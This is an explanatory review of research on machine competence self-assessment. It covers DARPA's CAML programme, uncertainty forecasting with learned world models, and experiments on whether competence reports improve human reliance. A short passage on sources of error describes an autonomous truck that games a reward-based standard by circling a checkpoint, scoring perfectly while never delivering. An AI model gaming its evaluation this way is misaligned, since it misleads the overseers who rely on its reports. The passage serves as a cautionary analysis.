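### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in January 2019. DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems could not tell people in real time when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. It wanted learning systems that would continuously assess their own performance and describe both their strategies and the situations those strategies suit.

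According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA's CAML programme would judge the accuracy of a machine's report, not how people perceived it. A system could therefore do well without improving anyone's decisions. The call for proposals also ruled out methods handcrafted for a single application.

Keller's *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. SRI's *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) aims to give people a fuller picture of a learning system's competence. BAE Systems worked with MIT on MindfuL, auditing software for machine learning. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports that the first release could detect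 when a system encountered an environment it had not been trained for.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a later version from BAE's team. The system being assessed was a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The team generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, darkness and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them.

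A second model then learned which conditions affected the network's errors and its "strategies" (groups of similar activation patterns). The software predicts both the error and the strategy from the conditions in a new image. If the network uses a strategy in the dark that it otherwise uses only in sunshine, its distance estimate is suspect.

Planer and Sierchio's account gives four measures, with results from the programme's second year.

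| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the software correctly identifies the conditions that control competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the right strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over likely strategies |
| Fidelity | How well its performance estimates match actual performance, based on the Brier score | 80% with a summary of a few combinations of conditions, 99% with all the learned detail |
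| Reliability | How often the machine meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

Coverage here refers to conditions such as darkness, not to whether an MDP includes everything the user cares about. Reliability is the only one of the four that concerns the machine's own results. An operator might require the car to detect 99 percent of obstacles in time when it is sunny. The software suggests an alternative if it predicts that the network will miss this target.

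The fidelity figures are hard to interpret because Planer and Sierchio don't explain how they convert a Brier score to a percentage. If fidelity is 1 minus the Brier score, a network that is right 99 percent of the time could reach 99 percent fidelity by always reporting 0.99. The lower figure may be more relevant to operators, who are more likely to read a short summary than the full set of conditions. All the images came from a simulator, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

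DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

### Forecasts from learned world models

Also under the programme, researchers at Draper, an engineering company in Massachusetts, and the University of Colorado Boulder extended outcome assessment to machines without a hand-written model. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the software simulates runs in this learned world model.

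Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) that is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory of earlier steps. Its encoder turns the run so far into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, z. Its decoder uses z, the run so far and the latest action to predict the next state. Different values of z can lead to different futures, so the model can represent separate outcomes, such as a ball bouncing left or right, that a single bell curve can't.

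Training minimises the loss

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t},z_t)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\,\|\,p(z_t)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is large when the decoder gave a low probability to what happened next. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a simple fixed distribution p. Keeping them close lets the software discard the encoder after training and draw z from p. The weight β rises gradually from 0 to above 1 because a poor balance between the terms can leave the model's forecasts with too little variety.

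The training data came from random actions, so the model isn't tied to one task or policy. A forecast works as follows:

1. The software observes the real starting state, and makes no further observations.
2. A planner chooses an action, using a simpler network that predicts a single future.
3. The world model draws the next state at random from its predictions.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the task ends.
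5. It repeats the whole forecast, for example 100 times, and counts how many runs meet the user's criteria.

The researchers tested the model on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and in Pusher, a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target. Some versions added random noise to the actions, and one varied the arm's strength without including it in the state. For one starting position in Pusher, the software could report an 83 percent chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds.

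The two baselines were a network without memory, which predicts a bell curve at each step, and a recurrent network, which predicts a single future. The table gives Brier scores over 1,000 forecasts for each task.

| Task | Recurrent VAE | Bell-curve network | Single-future network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
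| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

Both baselines did worse on CartPole with noise than always reporting 0.5, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The single-future network can report only 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals its error rate, and it was wrong in nearly half of those runs. The VAE was also the best calibrated on Pusher, though not perfectly.

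The VAE's lead is convincing because all three models faced the same tasks, but its scores on different tasks are harder to compare. It did best when the arm's strength was hidden, which should make forecasting harder. Perhaps the arm succeeded or failed more consistently in that version. If it succeeded in 94 percent of runs, a model that always reported 0.94 would also score about 0.06.

### Randomness and ignorance

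Forecasts can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or influences the model cannot observe, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. For example, a truck's forecast of which way a gang will go has aleatoric uncertainty if the gang chooses by tossing a coin, and epistemic uncertainty if the truck has rarely encountered that gang.

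A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and see how much they disagree. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, did this with an ensemble of VAEs. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the combined forecast minus that average.

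Suppose two networks both give the gang a 50 percent chance of going north. The combined forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network instead gives north a 100 percent chance and the other gives south a 100 percent chance, the combined forecast is still 50 percent, but each network's entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. A dispatcher could reduce this uncertainty by collecting more records of the gang, but more records would not reduce the uncertainty in the first case.

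A VAE trained directly on the data may treat its own errors as randomness in the world. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent this. They first trained an ensemble of recurrent networks that each predict one future. For each training run, they then picked one of these networks at random and trained a VAE on the difference between the actual outcome and that network's prediction.

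Suppose a truck takes 46 seconds to drive a block, and three networks predict 38, 40 and 42. The average prediction is 40, so the total error is six seconds. For the network that predicted 42, the two seconds above the average count as epistemic and the remaining four as aleatoric (random). The method can remove only errors on which the networks disagree, so if all three had predicted 40, it would count all six seconds as aleatoric, even if the networks had all made the same mistake.

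The researchers tested this residual VAE on a noisy Pusher and on a simulated drone that had to reach a target in time while carrying a load of unknown mass. They trained each model twice, once with ample data and once with much less (a tenth as much for Pusher). The table gives Brier scores over 250 scenarios for each task.

| Task and training data | Residual VAE | VAE trained directly | Bell-curve network |
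|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ample | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, limited | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, limited | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The residual VAE was the most accurate in every row. Its predicted states were also the closest to the observed ones, over 120 time steps for Pusher and 60 for the drone. With less data, the directly trained VAE's predicted states usually drifted further from the observed ones, which suggests it was double counting.

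The results for the drone are still weak. With limited data, the residual VAE scored 0.245, about what it would have scored by always reporting 0.5. The bell-curve network's forecasts were off by at least 78 percentage points on average, so it was usually confident and wrong.

The directly trained VAE, the design from 2022, scored 0.391 here with ample data, compared with 0.119 on a noisy Pusher in the earlier study. The two studies used different success criteria and test scenarios, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the size of the residual VAE's advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

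### Drones that learn to fly

In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) used a learned world model to compute outcome scores for a simulated drone. Draper describes the drone's mission as collecting data from a radio tower without being detected by an adversary.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its actions, breaks several assumptions behind the original outcome score. There is no explicit table of transition probabilities, and there may be no fixed policy, because the drone's planner chooses each action as it flies. The researchers therefore added generalized outcome assessment, which does not depend on reward totals.

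*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* extended this work to a small aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit six targets. Its world model learned from 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions. The researchers then simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 metres per second.

| Result | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Average battery left | 52% | 27% |
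| Average number of targets visited | 3 | 2.5 |
| Confidence in keeping at least 40% of the battery | Very good | Very bad |
| Confidence in visiting at least three targets | Very good | Fair |

The scores changed sensibly with the wind, but the study did not compare them with the results of separate flights. It is also unclear whether the study tested the learned model's forecasts, because a diagram shows the software sampling runs from that model, while the text describes sampling them from the Gazebo simulator. If the text is right, the learned model only helped choose the aircraft's actions.

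Forecasts of this kind need a model that predicts what will happen next. Model-free reinforcement learning learns directly which action to take, without such a model. A model-free truck might choose excellent turns, but it could not simulate where the gang goes afterwards. Some model-free methods also learn the value of each state, but that is only an average. Engineers could train a separate world model for the truck, since the one from 2022 works with any policy. Otherwise they would have to rely on records of past runs, as conformal prediction does.

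### Outside the training conditions

Testing in unfamiliar conditions is different from training with less data, and the 2022 study of world models left it to future work. The ensemble study included a small test in which the Pusher arm had 30 seconds to get the ball to its target. In one case, the starting states were outside the range of the training data.

| Conditions | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
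|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Familiar, noise | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar, no noise | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the unfamiliar case, as it should be. But the forecast chance of success was higher there than in the noisy case, so a user who saw only that figure would think the unfamiliar task was safer. Acharya and colleagues did not report how often the arm actually succeeded, so these results don't show whether the 84.3 percent forecast was accurate.

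Showing the epistemic uncertainty next to the forecast would give the user some warning, but the study does not establish how many bits is too many. The warning can also fail. If every network in the ensemble learned from records in which the gang never rode faster than 60 kilometres an hour, they may all make the same wrong prediction for a gang that rides at 90, and the reported uncertainty would be low because they agree.

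## Experiments on whether competence reports improve reliance

Even a perfectly accurate report is useless if it doesn't improve how the dispatcher uses the truck. Researchers can test this by giving reports to some people and not others, then comparing how the two groups use the same machine. Few have done this with robots, and the existing studies are short.

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle with four stages. The robot assesses its proficiency and communicates the result, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot then perceives the person's intentions, values and assessments. An experiment that records only how people use the robot measures the combined result of the first three stages. If reports make no difference, the assessment may have been wrong,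 the wording may have been unclear, or people may have understood the report and ignored it.

### Approving and cancelling deliveries

The most direct test used the doughnut truck. The researchers recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and Israelsen and colleagues summarized the results in 2025. Participants saw randomly generated maps with different starting positions and destinations, and approved or cancelled each run. The truck planned its route by tree search. Each group received the outcome score, the solver quality score, both or neither, with the scores expressed in words. Participants earned money for approved runs that ended in a delivery, with a heavy penalty for captures and a light one for cancelled runs.

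The group that received both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Its members also reported more trust in the truck's planner, though the 2025 paper describes this effect as small. The paper gives no averages or effect sizes, so the reports may have added many deliveries or very few. It is also unclear from the paper whether either report helped on its own.

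The number of completed deliveries is a poor measure of a dispatcher's judgement. Suppose there are 20 maps, half with a 90 percent chance of delivery and half with a 30 percent chance. Under the payoffs used earlier, a dispatcher who approves every run can expect 12 deliveries and eight captures, for a loss of 120 points. One who approves only the easy maps can expect fewer deliveries, nine, but only one capture and ten cancelled runs, for a gain of ten points. A higher delivery count is an improvement only if captures did not rise with it, and the summary gives no figures for captures.

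Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of calibration. The delivery task was difficult and the truck often failed, so a large rise would have suggested that people were impressed merely by having a report. That is reasonable, but trust would also rise only slightly if the report hardly influenced anyone. Comparing each participant's trust on easy and hard maps would distinguish the two explanations better than one average.

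The solver report's contribution is also uncertain. The summary refers readers to the appendix discussed earlier for the study's maps, and in that appendix the trusted solver apparently planned the deliveries too. If the experiment used those plans, the solver score reflected only the surrogate's errors, and participants with both reports may simply have had two clues about how difficult the map was.

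### Steering a robot past craters

Participants had more to do in the grid-world study by Conlon and colleagues, which used the five confidence labels mentioned earlier. The 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were aged 23 to 77. Each had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and seven high. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves, switch between the two at any time or abort the task. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square when it was driving itself. The screen showed only nearby obstacles and areas the robot had already explored.

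The researchers varied three things:

- **Driving:** Some participants had a robot that followed its computed policy. Others had an erratic one, which followed the policy half the time and otherwise moved at random.
- **Accuracy of reports:** Some participants received informed reports, computed from 100 simulated runs. Others received labels that the software picked at random.
- **Presence of reports:** Each participant also did a group of tasks with no report at all.

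Participants first took a short quiz and practised with a robot that drove well. They then did about eight tasks in sets of four, filling in a trust questionnaire after each set. They received a base rate plus a bonus that depended on how many of their initial five points remained.

| How a task ended | Points left |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the goal by itself | 5 |
| The robot reached the goal after ten manual moves | 4 |
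| The participant aborted at once | 2 |
| The robot fell into a crater | 0 |

Under these rules, aborting immediately was better than letting the robot drive whenever its chance of success was below 40 percent. Someone who manually steered the robot to the end of a 30-square route finished with two points, the same as for aborting at the start, so participants had little reason to take over for long.

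### Fewer failures and more aborts

Failures were significantly less common with informed reports than without reports in a comparison of 904 tasks (χ² = 19.8, p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, of 0.22. With two conditions, V is the square root of χ²/904, or about 0.15, which is a small effect by the usual conventions. The test also treats every task as independent, although each participant contributed several.

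How well the robot drove mattered much more. The same kind of test, comparing good and erratic driving, gave a χ² of 164 and a V of about 0.35.

The test of informed reports compared the mix of successes, failures and aborts. Aborts rose as failures fell, which does not establish that more robots reached the goal. Participants gained two points when an abort replaced a failure but lost three when it replaced a success, so extra aborts raised their scores only if more than 60% of those aborts replaced failures.

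The balance could be different for a real robot. Conlon and colleagues motivate the study with a robot vehicle whose loss could end a mission, and an operator in that position might give up several successes to avoid one failure.

Average self-reported trust was slightly higher with informed reports on the questionnaire's capability and reliability scales, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). Both tests were one-tailed, for an increase only, and two-tailed tests would have given about 0.12 and 0.51. The abstract nevertheless lists "small increases in self-reported trust" among the results. Good driving, by contrast, raised trust by at least one standard deviation on both scales.

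The trust tests also appear to count each questionnaire several times. The 155 participants had two questionnaires each, for a maximum of 310, but one test has about 1,150 degrees of freedom, which should not exceed the number of observations. Correcting this would make the small gains from reports even less certain, though the effect of good driving is large enough to remain.

Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire hid an effect. It asks about the robot's performance, which participants may have taken to mean its driving rather than the quality of its reports. Someone can trust a robot's warnings because it drives badly and reports that it does, but a scale of this kind can't record that trust.

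### Measuring who has control

What people say about trust is less informative than how much they let the robot drive. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion, which they based partly on earlier work by de Visser and colleagues:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

Here the two quantities are the numbers of moves that the robot and the participant made. The result is 1 if the robot made every move, −1 if the participant did, and 0 if they shared the moves equally. If the robot made 24 moves and the participant made six, the result is 18/30, or 0.6.

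Participants steered significantly more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This was true of informed reports alone and of all reports together. They still let the robot drive part of the way after a "bad" or "very bad" label, which might reflect automation bias or the cost of manual moves.

The control proportion can mislead when robots differ in ability, because an erratic robot's extra moves count as robot control. Suppose a participant makes ten moves in each of two tasks. A competent robot that makes 20 moves gives a control proportion of 0.33, while one that makes 40 because it keeps going the wrong way gives 0.6, so the participant appears to rely more on the worse robot. Conlon and colleagues mention a related limit, that the measure assumes the robot's proficiency stays fixed during the task.

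The control proportion measures how much control people hand over, but not whether they should have. It is the same whether someone takes over because of an accurate warning or a random one.

### What random reports reveal

Participants tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. Conlon and colleagues see this as a reason to ensure that robots assess themselves accurately. This tendency also affects how to interpret the fall in failures.

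Random reports can reduce failures even though they contain no information. Two of the five labels are "bad" and "very bad", so about 40 percent of random reports were warnings. Suppose a robot fails half its tasks, and people abort whenever they read a warning. They would abort 40 percent of tasks, which would cut both failures and successes from 50 to 30 percent of all tasks and lower the average score from 2.5 points to 2.3.

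A fair test would compare informed reports with random ones. The paper plots outcomes and trust for random reports, but its statistical tests compare only informed reports with no reports. It therefore does not establish that informed reports work better than random ones, though it has the control group needed to test this.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed published a second paper in 2022, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, which describes an online navigation study in which reports improved task performance, led to informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the study also compared computed reports with random ones. The two papers' designs match closely, which suggests that they may draw on the same participants. If so, they amount to one finding, and the second paper's claim about trust is stronger than the tests in the first one support.

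### Would a difficulty label do as well?

Conlon and colleagues suggest that aborts rose because the robot's assessment indicated to participants how hard the task was. If so, participants may have learned about the task rather than the robot's competence, and a sign reading "hard map" might have had the same effect.

The design of the grid-world study makes this likely. Conlon and colleagues write that the software computed informed reports by simulating the competent policy, and they do not mention a separate calculation for the erratic robot. A participant with that robot could read "very good confidence" on an easy map, then watch it drive into a crater. The reports would have differed between maps but not between good and bad drivers, so they would have worked as difficulty labels.

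The delivery study has the same limitation, because one type of planner controlled the truck throughout. When the machine never changes, its chance of success depends only on the map, so a well-made label for the map would be as good as the machine's assessment of itself.

Self-assessment should have an advantage when machines differ. Suppose two trucks are given the same hard map. One searches deeply and has a 70 percent chance of delivery, while the other searches less deeply and has a 40 percent chance. A dispatcher who knows only that trucks succeed on this map 55 percent of the time should cancel both runs, losing five points on each with the usual payoffs. If each truck reports its own odds, the dispatcher can approve the first run, losing two points on average, and cancel the second. The average loss per truck falls from 5 points to 3.5.

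An experiment could test this with at least two machines of different ability and four groups of people. One group would see no report, and the other three would each see one of a label for the map, the machine's own assessment or a random report. If the self-assessment group did no better than the label group, developers could use labels instead of building self-assessment into the machine.

Computed reports may be useful in practice even if they act only as labels, because simpler ways of producing labels are crude. Counting craters, for example, would make a map look dangerous even when all the craters are in a corner that the robot never visits. Simulated runs take account of where the robot goes, so an outcome score may be a convenient way to grade new maps, whether or not anyone regards it as self-knowledge.

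### A classifier that asks for help

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), a study from HRL Laboratories, kept the task and the machine's ability the same and changed only the quality of its self-assessment. Sixteen people worked with software that sorted photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. For each photograph, the screen showed either a request for help or a message that the software needed none, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The software's label and its confidence in that label appeared only afterwards, when the participant rated their trust.

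Every participant worked with two versions of the software, both of which labelled 80 percent of the photographs correctly. One based its confidence on the probability that the image classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the classifier was right. In the first round, with eight participants, the software asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold. The threshold started at 50 percent, fell by five points when the participant ignored a request, and rose by five when the participant took over unasked.

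| Average over 50 photographs, first round | Trained self-assessment | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that the participant let through | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Team accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Game score implied by the two kinds of mistake | 87 | 72 |

The last row follows from the scoring rules, which gave 100 points for a photograph if the participant made the right choice about taking over and none otherwise. A participant who never helped would have averaged 80 points, because the software was right 80 percent of the time. People scored below that with the poorer self-assessment, so they would have done better to ignore the software's requests for help, but they scored above it with the trained version.

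The poorer version looks better on team accuracy than on the game score, since the team reaches 90 percent and the software alone reaches 80. Accuracy doesn't count the effort of nine unnecessary takeovers, but the game score penalizes them as heavily as errors. A dispatcher with nothing else to do might prefer accuracy as the measure, while one who supervises ten trucks might prefer the game score.

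Participants' trust was about 34 percent higher with the trained self-assessment, a statistically significant difference. In a second round, eight other participants worked with both versions, and a neural network triggered requests for help based on the software's confidence and a prediction of the participant's trust. Trust in this round was 52 percent higher with the trained self-assessment. Both versions were equally accurate, but the higher trust seems justified because people could rely on the trained version when it did not ask for help.

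The study has serious limits, most of which Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge. All the participants were engineers and scientists at the company that built the system and has applied for a patent on it. They had experience with AI and could immediately review the result of each decision. Both versions of the system asked for help, so the study compares good reports with poor ones and has no group that worked without reports. The photographs were clear and easy to recognize, so a person who took over was almost certain to be right.

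Warmsley and colleagues contrast their result with a 2021 study by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing people an image classifier's confidence did not increase their trust in it. Trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that trust did not increase because the displayed confidence was the label probability. Their own results make this plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of requests for help.

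Constant reports can add to a person's workload, and some researchers have tried showing them only when needed. Warmsley and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which a system displayed a cue when it detected that a person trusted it too much or too little. The cues improved trust and team performance. In 2023, Fukuchi and Yamada developed a method that predicts whether a cue will change a person's reliance, and it avoided over- and under-reliance with fewer cues. With such a method, a dispatcher could see a warning only on maps where the truck's odds differ from what the dispatcher's past decisions suggest they expect.

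### The person's side of the comparison

A machine's competence report gives people only part of what they need to decide whether to take over. They also need to know how well they would do the task themselves.

People appear to weigh both their belief in an AI's accuracy and their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to rely on it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants chose over a series of trials whether to delegate to an AI. Those who believed more strongly in its accuracy delegated more, and those with more confidence in themselves delegated less. Both effects remained when analyzed together, and the effect of belief in the AI was larger. Confidence measured before the first trial did not significantly predict whether people delegated. A competence report might change someone's belief about the machine without changing whether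 they delegate, if they are sure they can do better.

Reports can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In an experiment where 270 people predicted incomes together with an AI, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examined whether people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence the AI displays. If it does, a report of high confidence could make an operator surer of both the truck and their own driving, and the two changes would partly cancel out when the operator decides who should drive.

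Whether better reliance on an AI improves decisions depends on how good the person's own judgment is. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted incomes with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often when it showed high confidence, so the display helped calibrate their trust. But their final decisions were no more accurate, probably because they knew little that the AI did not.

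If an AI is right in 60 percent of the cases where it shows low confidence, and the person is also right in 60 percent of those cases, switching to the person's answer gains nothing on average. In the photograph task, people were almost always right, so each request for help that the participant correctly accepted turned an error into a success.

### Online workers and trained operators

Most participants in the robot studies were online workers who played for small bonuses. The strongest evidence about trained operators comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, put 30 flight instructors in a moving flight simulator with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other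 half also saw its continually updated confidence.

Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The updates gave the odds that the aid was right in each case, whereas a fixed reliability figure gives only an average. However, the aid advised pilots about icing and did not predict whether its own plan would succeed. The result supports showing confidence case by case more than it supports any particular way of computing it.

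No comparable study exists for trained robot operators. Israelsen and colleagues list the 2024 article by Conlon and colleagues on event-triggered reports among the human participant studies with similar findings, and note that because it used a physical robot, successes and failures had visible consequences. But Conlon was the only supervisor in the article's demonstration, so the demonstration can't show that reports improve reliance.

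Participants in the grid-world study saw only about four reports each, too few to discover that a robot's labels were random. Experienced operators may be less likely to follow inaccurate reports, provided they see how the runs end. After months of supervising a robot, an operator might notice that it succeeds as often after "very bad" as after "very good" and stop paying attention to the labels. Experience may also make accurate reports less useful, since a dispatcher who has watched hundreds of runs might recognize a hard map without help.

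Competence reports probably help more when the operator has a higher workload. The grid-world participants could watch a single robot the whole time and take over when it headed for a crater, which made up for the lack of a report. Warmsley and colleagues point out that autonomous machines are most useful when they free a person to do other things. An operator in charge of several trucks can't watch them all, and has to use their reports to decide which one needs attention.

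## When the machine's model of itself is wrong

An operator who supervises several trucks through their reports is vulnerable to any error the trucks share. Trucks from one manufacturer usually run the same software, with the same model of how the truck and the gang move. If that model is too optimistic, every report will be too high and none will stand out.

The truck uses the same model to plan and to predict how the run will end. Part of that model is a self-model, which represents the truck's abilities and how its actions turn out. A mistake in the model can lead the truck to choose a bad route, and the software will then rate that route using the same faulty model.

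### Six legs

Suppose a route has six legs, and the gang may catch the truck on any of them. The truck's model gives it a 95 percent chance of getting through each leg, but the true chance is 80 percent because the gang rides faster than the designers assumed. If the legs are independent, the chance of delivery is the chance of getting through one leg, raised to the sixth power.

| | Truck's model | Reality |
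|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through one leg | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of delivery | 74% | 26% |
| Outcome score | +0.47 | −0.48 |
| Label | Good | Bad |
| Average result of approving the run | −0.6 points | −19.5 points |

This version of the outcome score is based on the odds of success (α = 0, k = 1) and equals the chance of success minus the chance of failure. Cancelling loses five points. A dispatcher who relies on the report will approve the run and, on average, lose 14.5 points more than necessary.

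A much smaller error can also change the decision. With these payoffs, approval is right only if the truck's chance on each leg is above about 92.5 percent, so a model that overestimates that chance by three points can turn a correct cancellation into an approval.

Running more simulations makes the forecast more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 26 percent. With 100 simulated runs, the forecast will usually fall within nine points of 74 percent, and with 10,000 it will usually fall within one point. Solver quality stays at about 1, because the trusted solver also plans with the 95 percent figure.

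Planning can add to the overestimate. Suppose ten routes each have a true 70 percent chance of delivery, and the model's estimates range from 60 to 80 percent. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the route with the highest one, so the software reports 80 percent.

### How long the error takes to find

Real runs can reveal the error, because each leg gives some evidence about which rate is right. A capture is four times as likely if the truck's chance per leg is 80 percent as it is if the chance is 95 percent, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 80 by four. A completed leg multiplies those odds by 80/95, or 0.84. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and if the true chance is 80 percent, the average gain per leg is

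$$0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} \approx 0.14$$

The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 21 legs to gather. A truck that the gang catches this often starts only 3.7 legs per run on average, so 21 legs take about six runs. The dispatcher scores about 87 points lower by approving those six runs than by cancelling them.

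This calculation is favourable to the engineers because it assumes that the true rate is one of the two they compare. The table shows what happens when the true rate is neither of these, and when the error is smaller.

| True chance per leg | Rates compared | Legs needed for 20 to 1 | Runs needed | Extra loss per approved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% and 80% | 21 | 6 | 14.5 points |
| 85% | 95% and 80% | 48 | 12 | 9.9 points |
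| 92% | 95% and 92% | 371 | 75 | 0.7 points |

Small errors take much longer to find, but they do less harm per run. The calculation also starts from even odds. Engineers who initially thought 95 percent was ten times as likely as 80 percent would need about 38 legs, or ten runs.

Counting captures is a slow way to test a model. If the model assumes that the gang never exceeds 60 kilometres an hour and a reliable sensor records it at 90, that one reading shows the model is wrong. The surprise index uses readings of this kind, but it can help only if the software monitors a quantity that the model gets wrong.

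A model that underestimates the truck's competence can stay wrong indefinitely. If it gives the truck an 80 percent chance of completing each leg when the true figure is 95, the software forecasts a 26 percent chance of delivery and the dispatcher cancels every run. The loss is only 4.4 points a run, but because the truck never drives, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the model.

### Five sources of error

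Designers make many assumptions that can later fail. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the delivery truck's designers may have assumed that it fits on every road, can clear potholes and rocks, and can always determine its own position. They may also have assumed that its processor will keep working properly, but it might not in hot weather or on bumpy roads.

| Source of error | Example | What could reveal it |
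|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The gang rides faster than the model assumes | A log of what followed each action |
| Wear or damage | Worn brakes slow the truck at junctions | A comparison with the same truck's earlier logs |
| Missing states | Rain makes the roadside sensors miss the gang, but the model has no variable for rain | Forecasts that fail more often in the rain, if someone has recorded the weather |
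| Wrong reward | The rewards leave out police tickets | Questions to the owner, or complaints |
| A standard the truck can game | The evaluator measures competence in the same reward points that the truck maximizes | A standard that counts deliveries |

Damage can affect the truck's self-assessment as well as its driving. An overheating processor may complete fewer simulations in the time available, which makes both the plan and the forecast worse. A faulty position sensor can send the truck down the wrong road while its log shows it on the right one.

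A wrong reward or a poor standard is harder to find by checking forecasts, because the forecasts may still be accurate. Suppose the designers add 300 points for each visit to a checkpoint, to encourage the truck to use a safe road, and keep the penalty of 100 points per step. A truck that circles the checkpoint and passes it every second step gains 100 points per circuit. If the standard is to finish with more than zero points, its outcome score could be 1 although it never delivers anything. Israelsen and colleagues warn that this could happen by accident when standards depend only on rewards. The truck's predicted and actual rewards would still agree closely.

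### The Dunning-Kruger comparison

Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, a cognitive bias in which people with little competence in an area overestimate their ability in it. The psychologist David Dunning's explanation is that people need knowledge and competence to recognize that they lack them. This fits the truck on the six-leg route, since knowing the gang's real speed would improve both the truck's driving and its forecast.

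The comparison with the Dunning-Kruger effect has limits. The effect links low ability to overestimation, but a machine can err in either direction at any level of ability. A truck with better brakes than those in its model may drive well and report too little confidence. Overestimates can also come from the planner's choice among routes, as in the ten-route example, rather than from incompetence. And engineers can open the truck's model and correct the gang's speed, which has no equivalent in a person.

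The operator can also have a mistaken view of their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which people who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. An operator like this might take over from a truck that would have done better alone, even if the truck's report was accurate.

### Whether the factors can check one another

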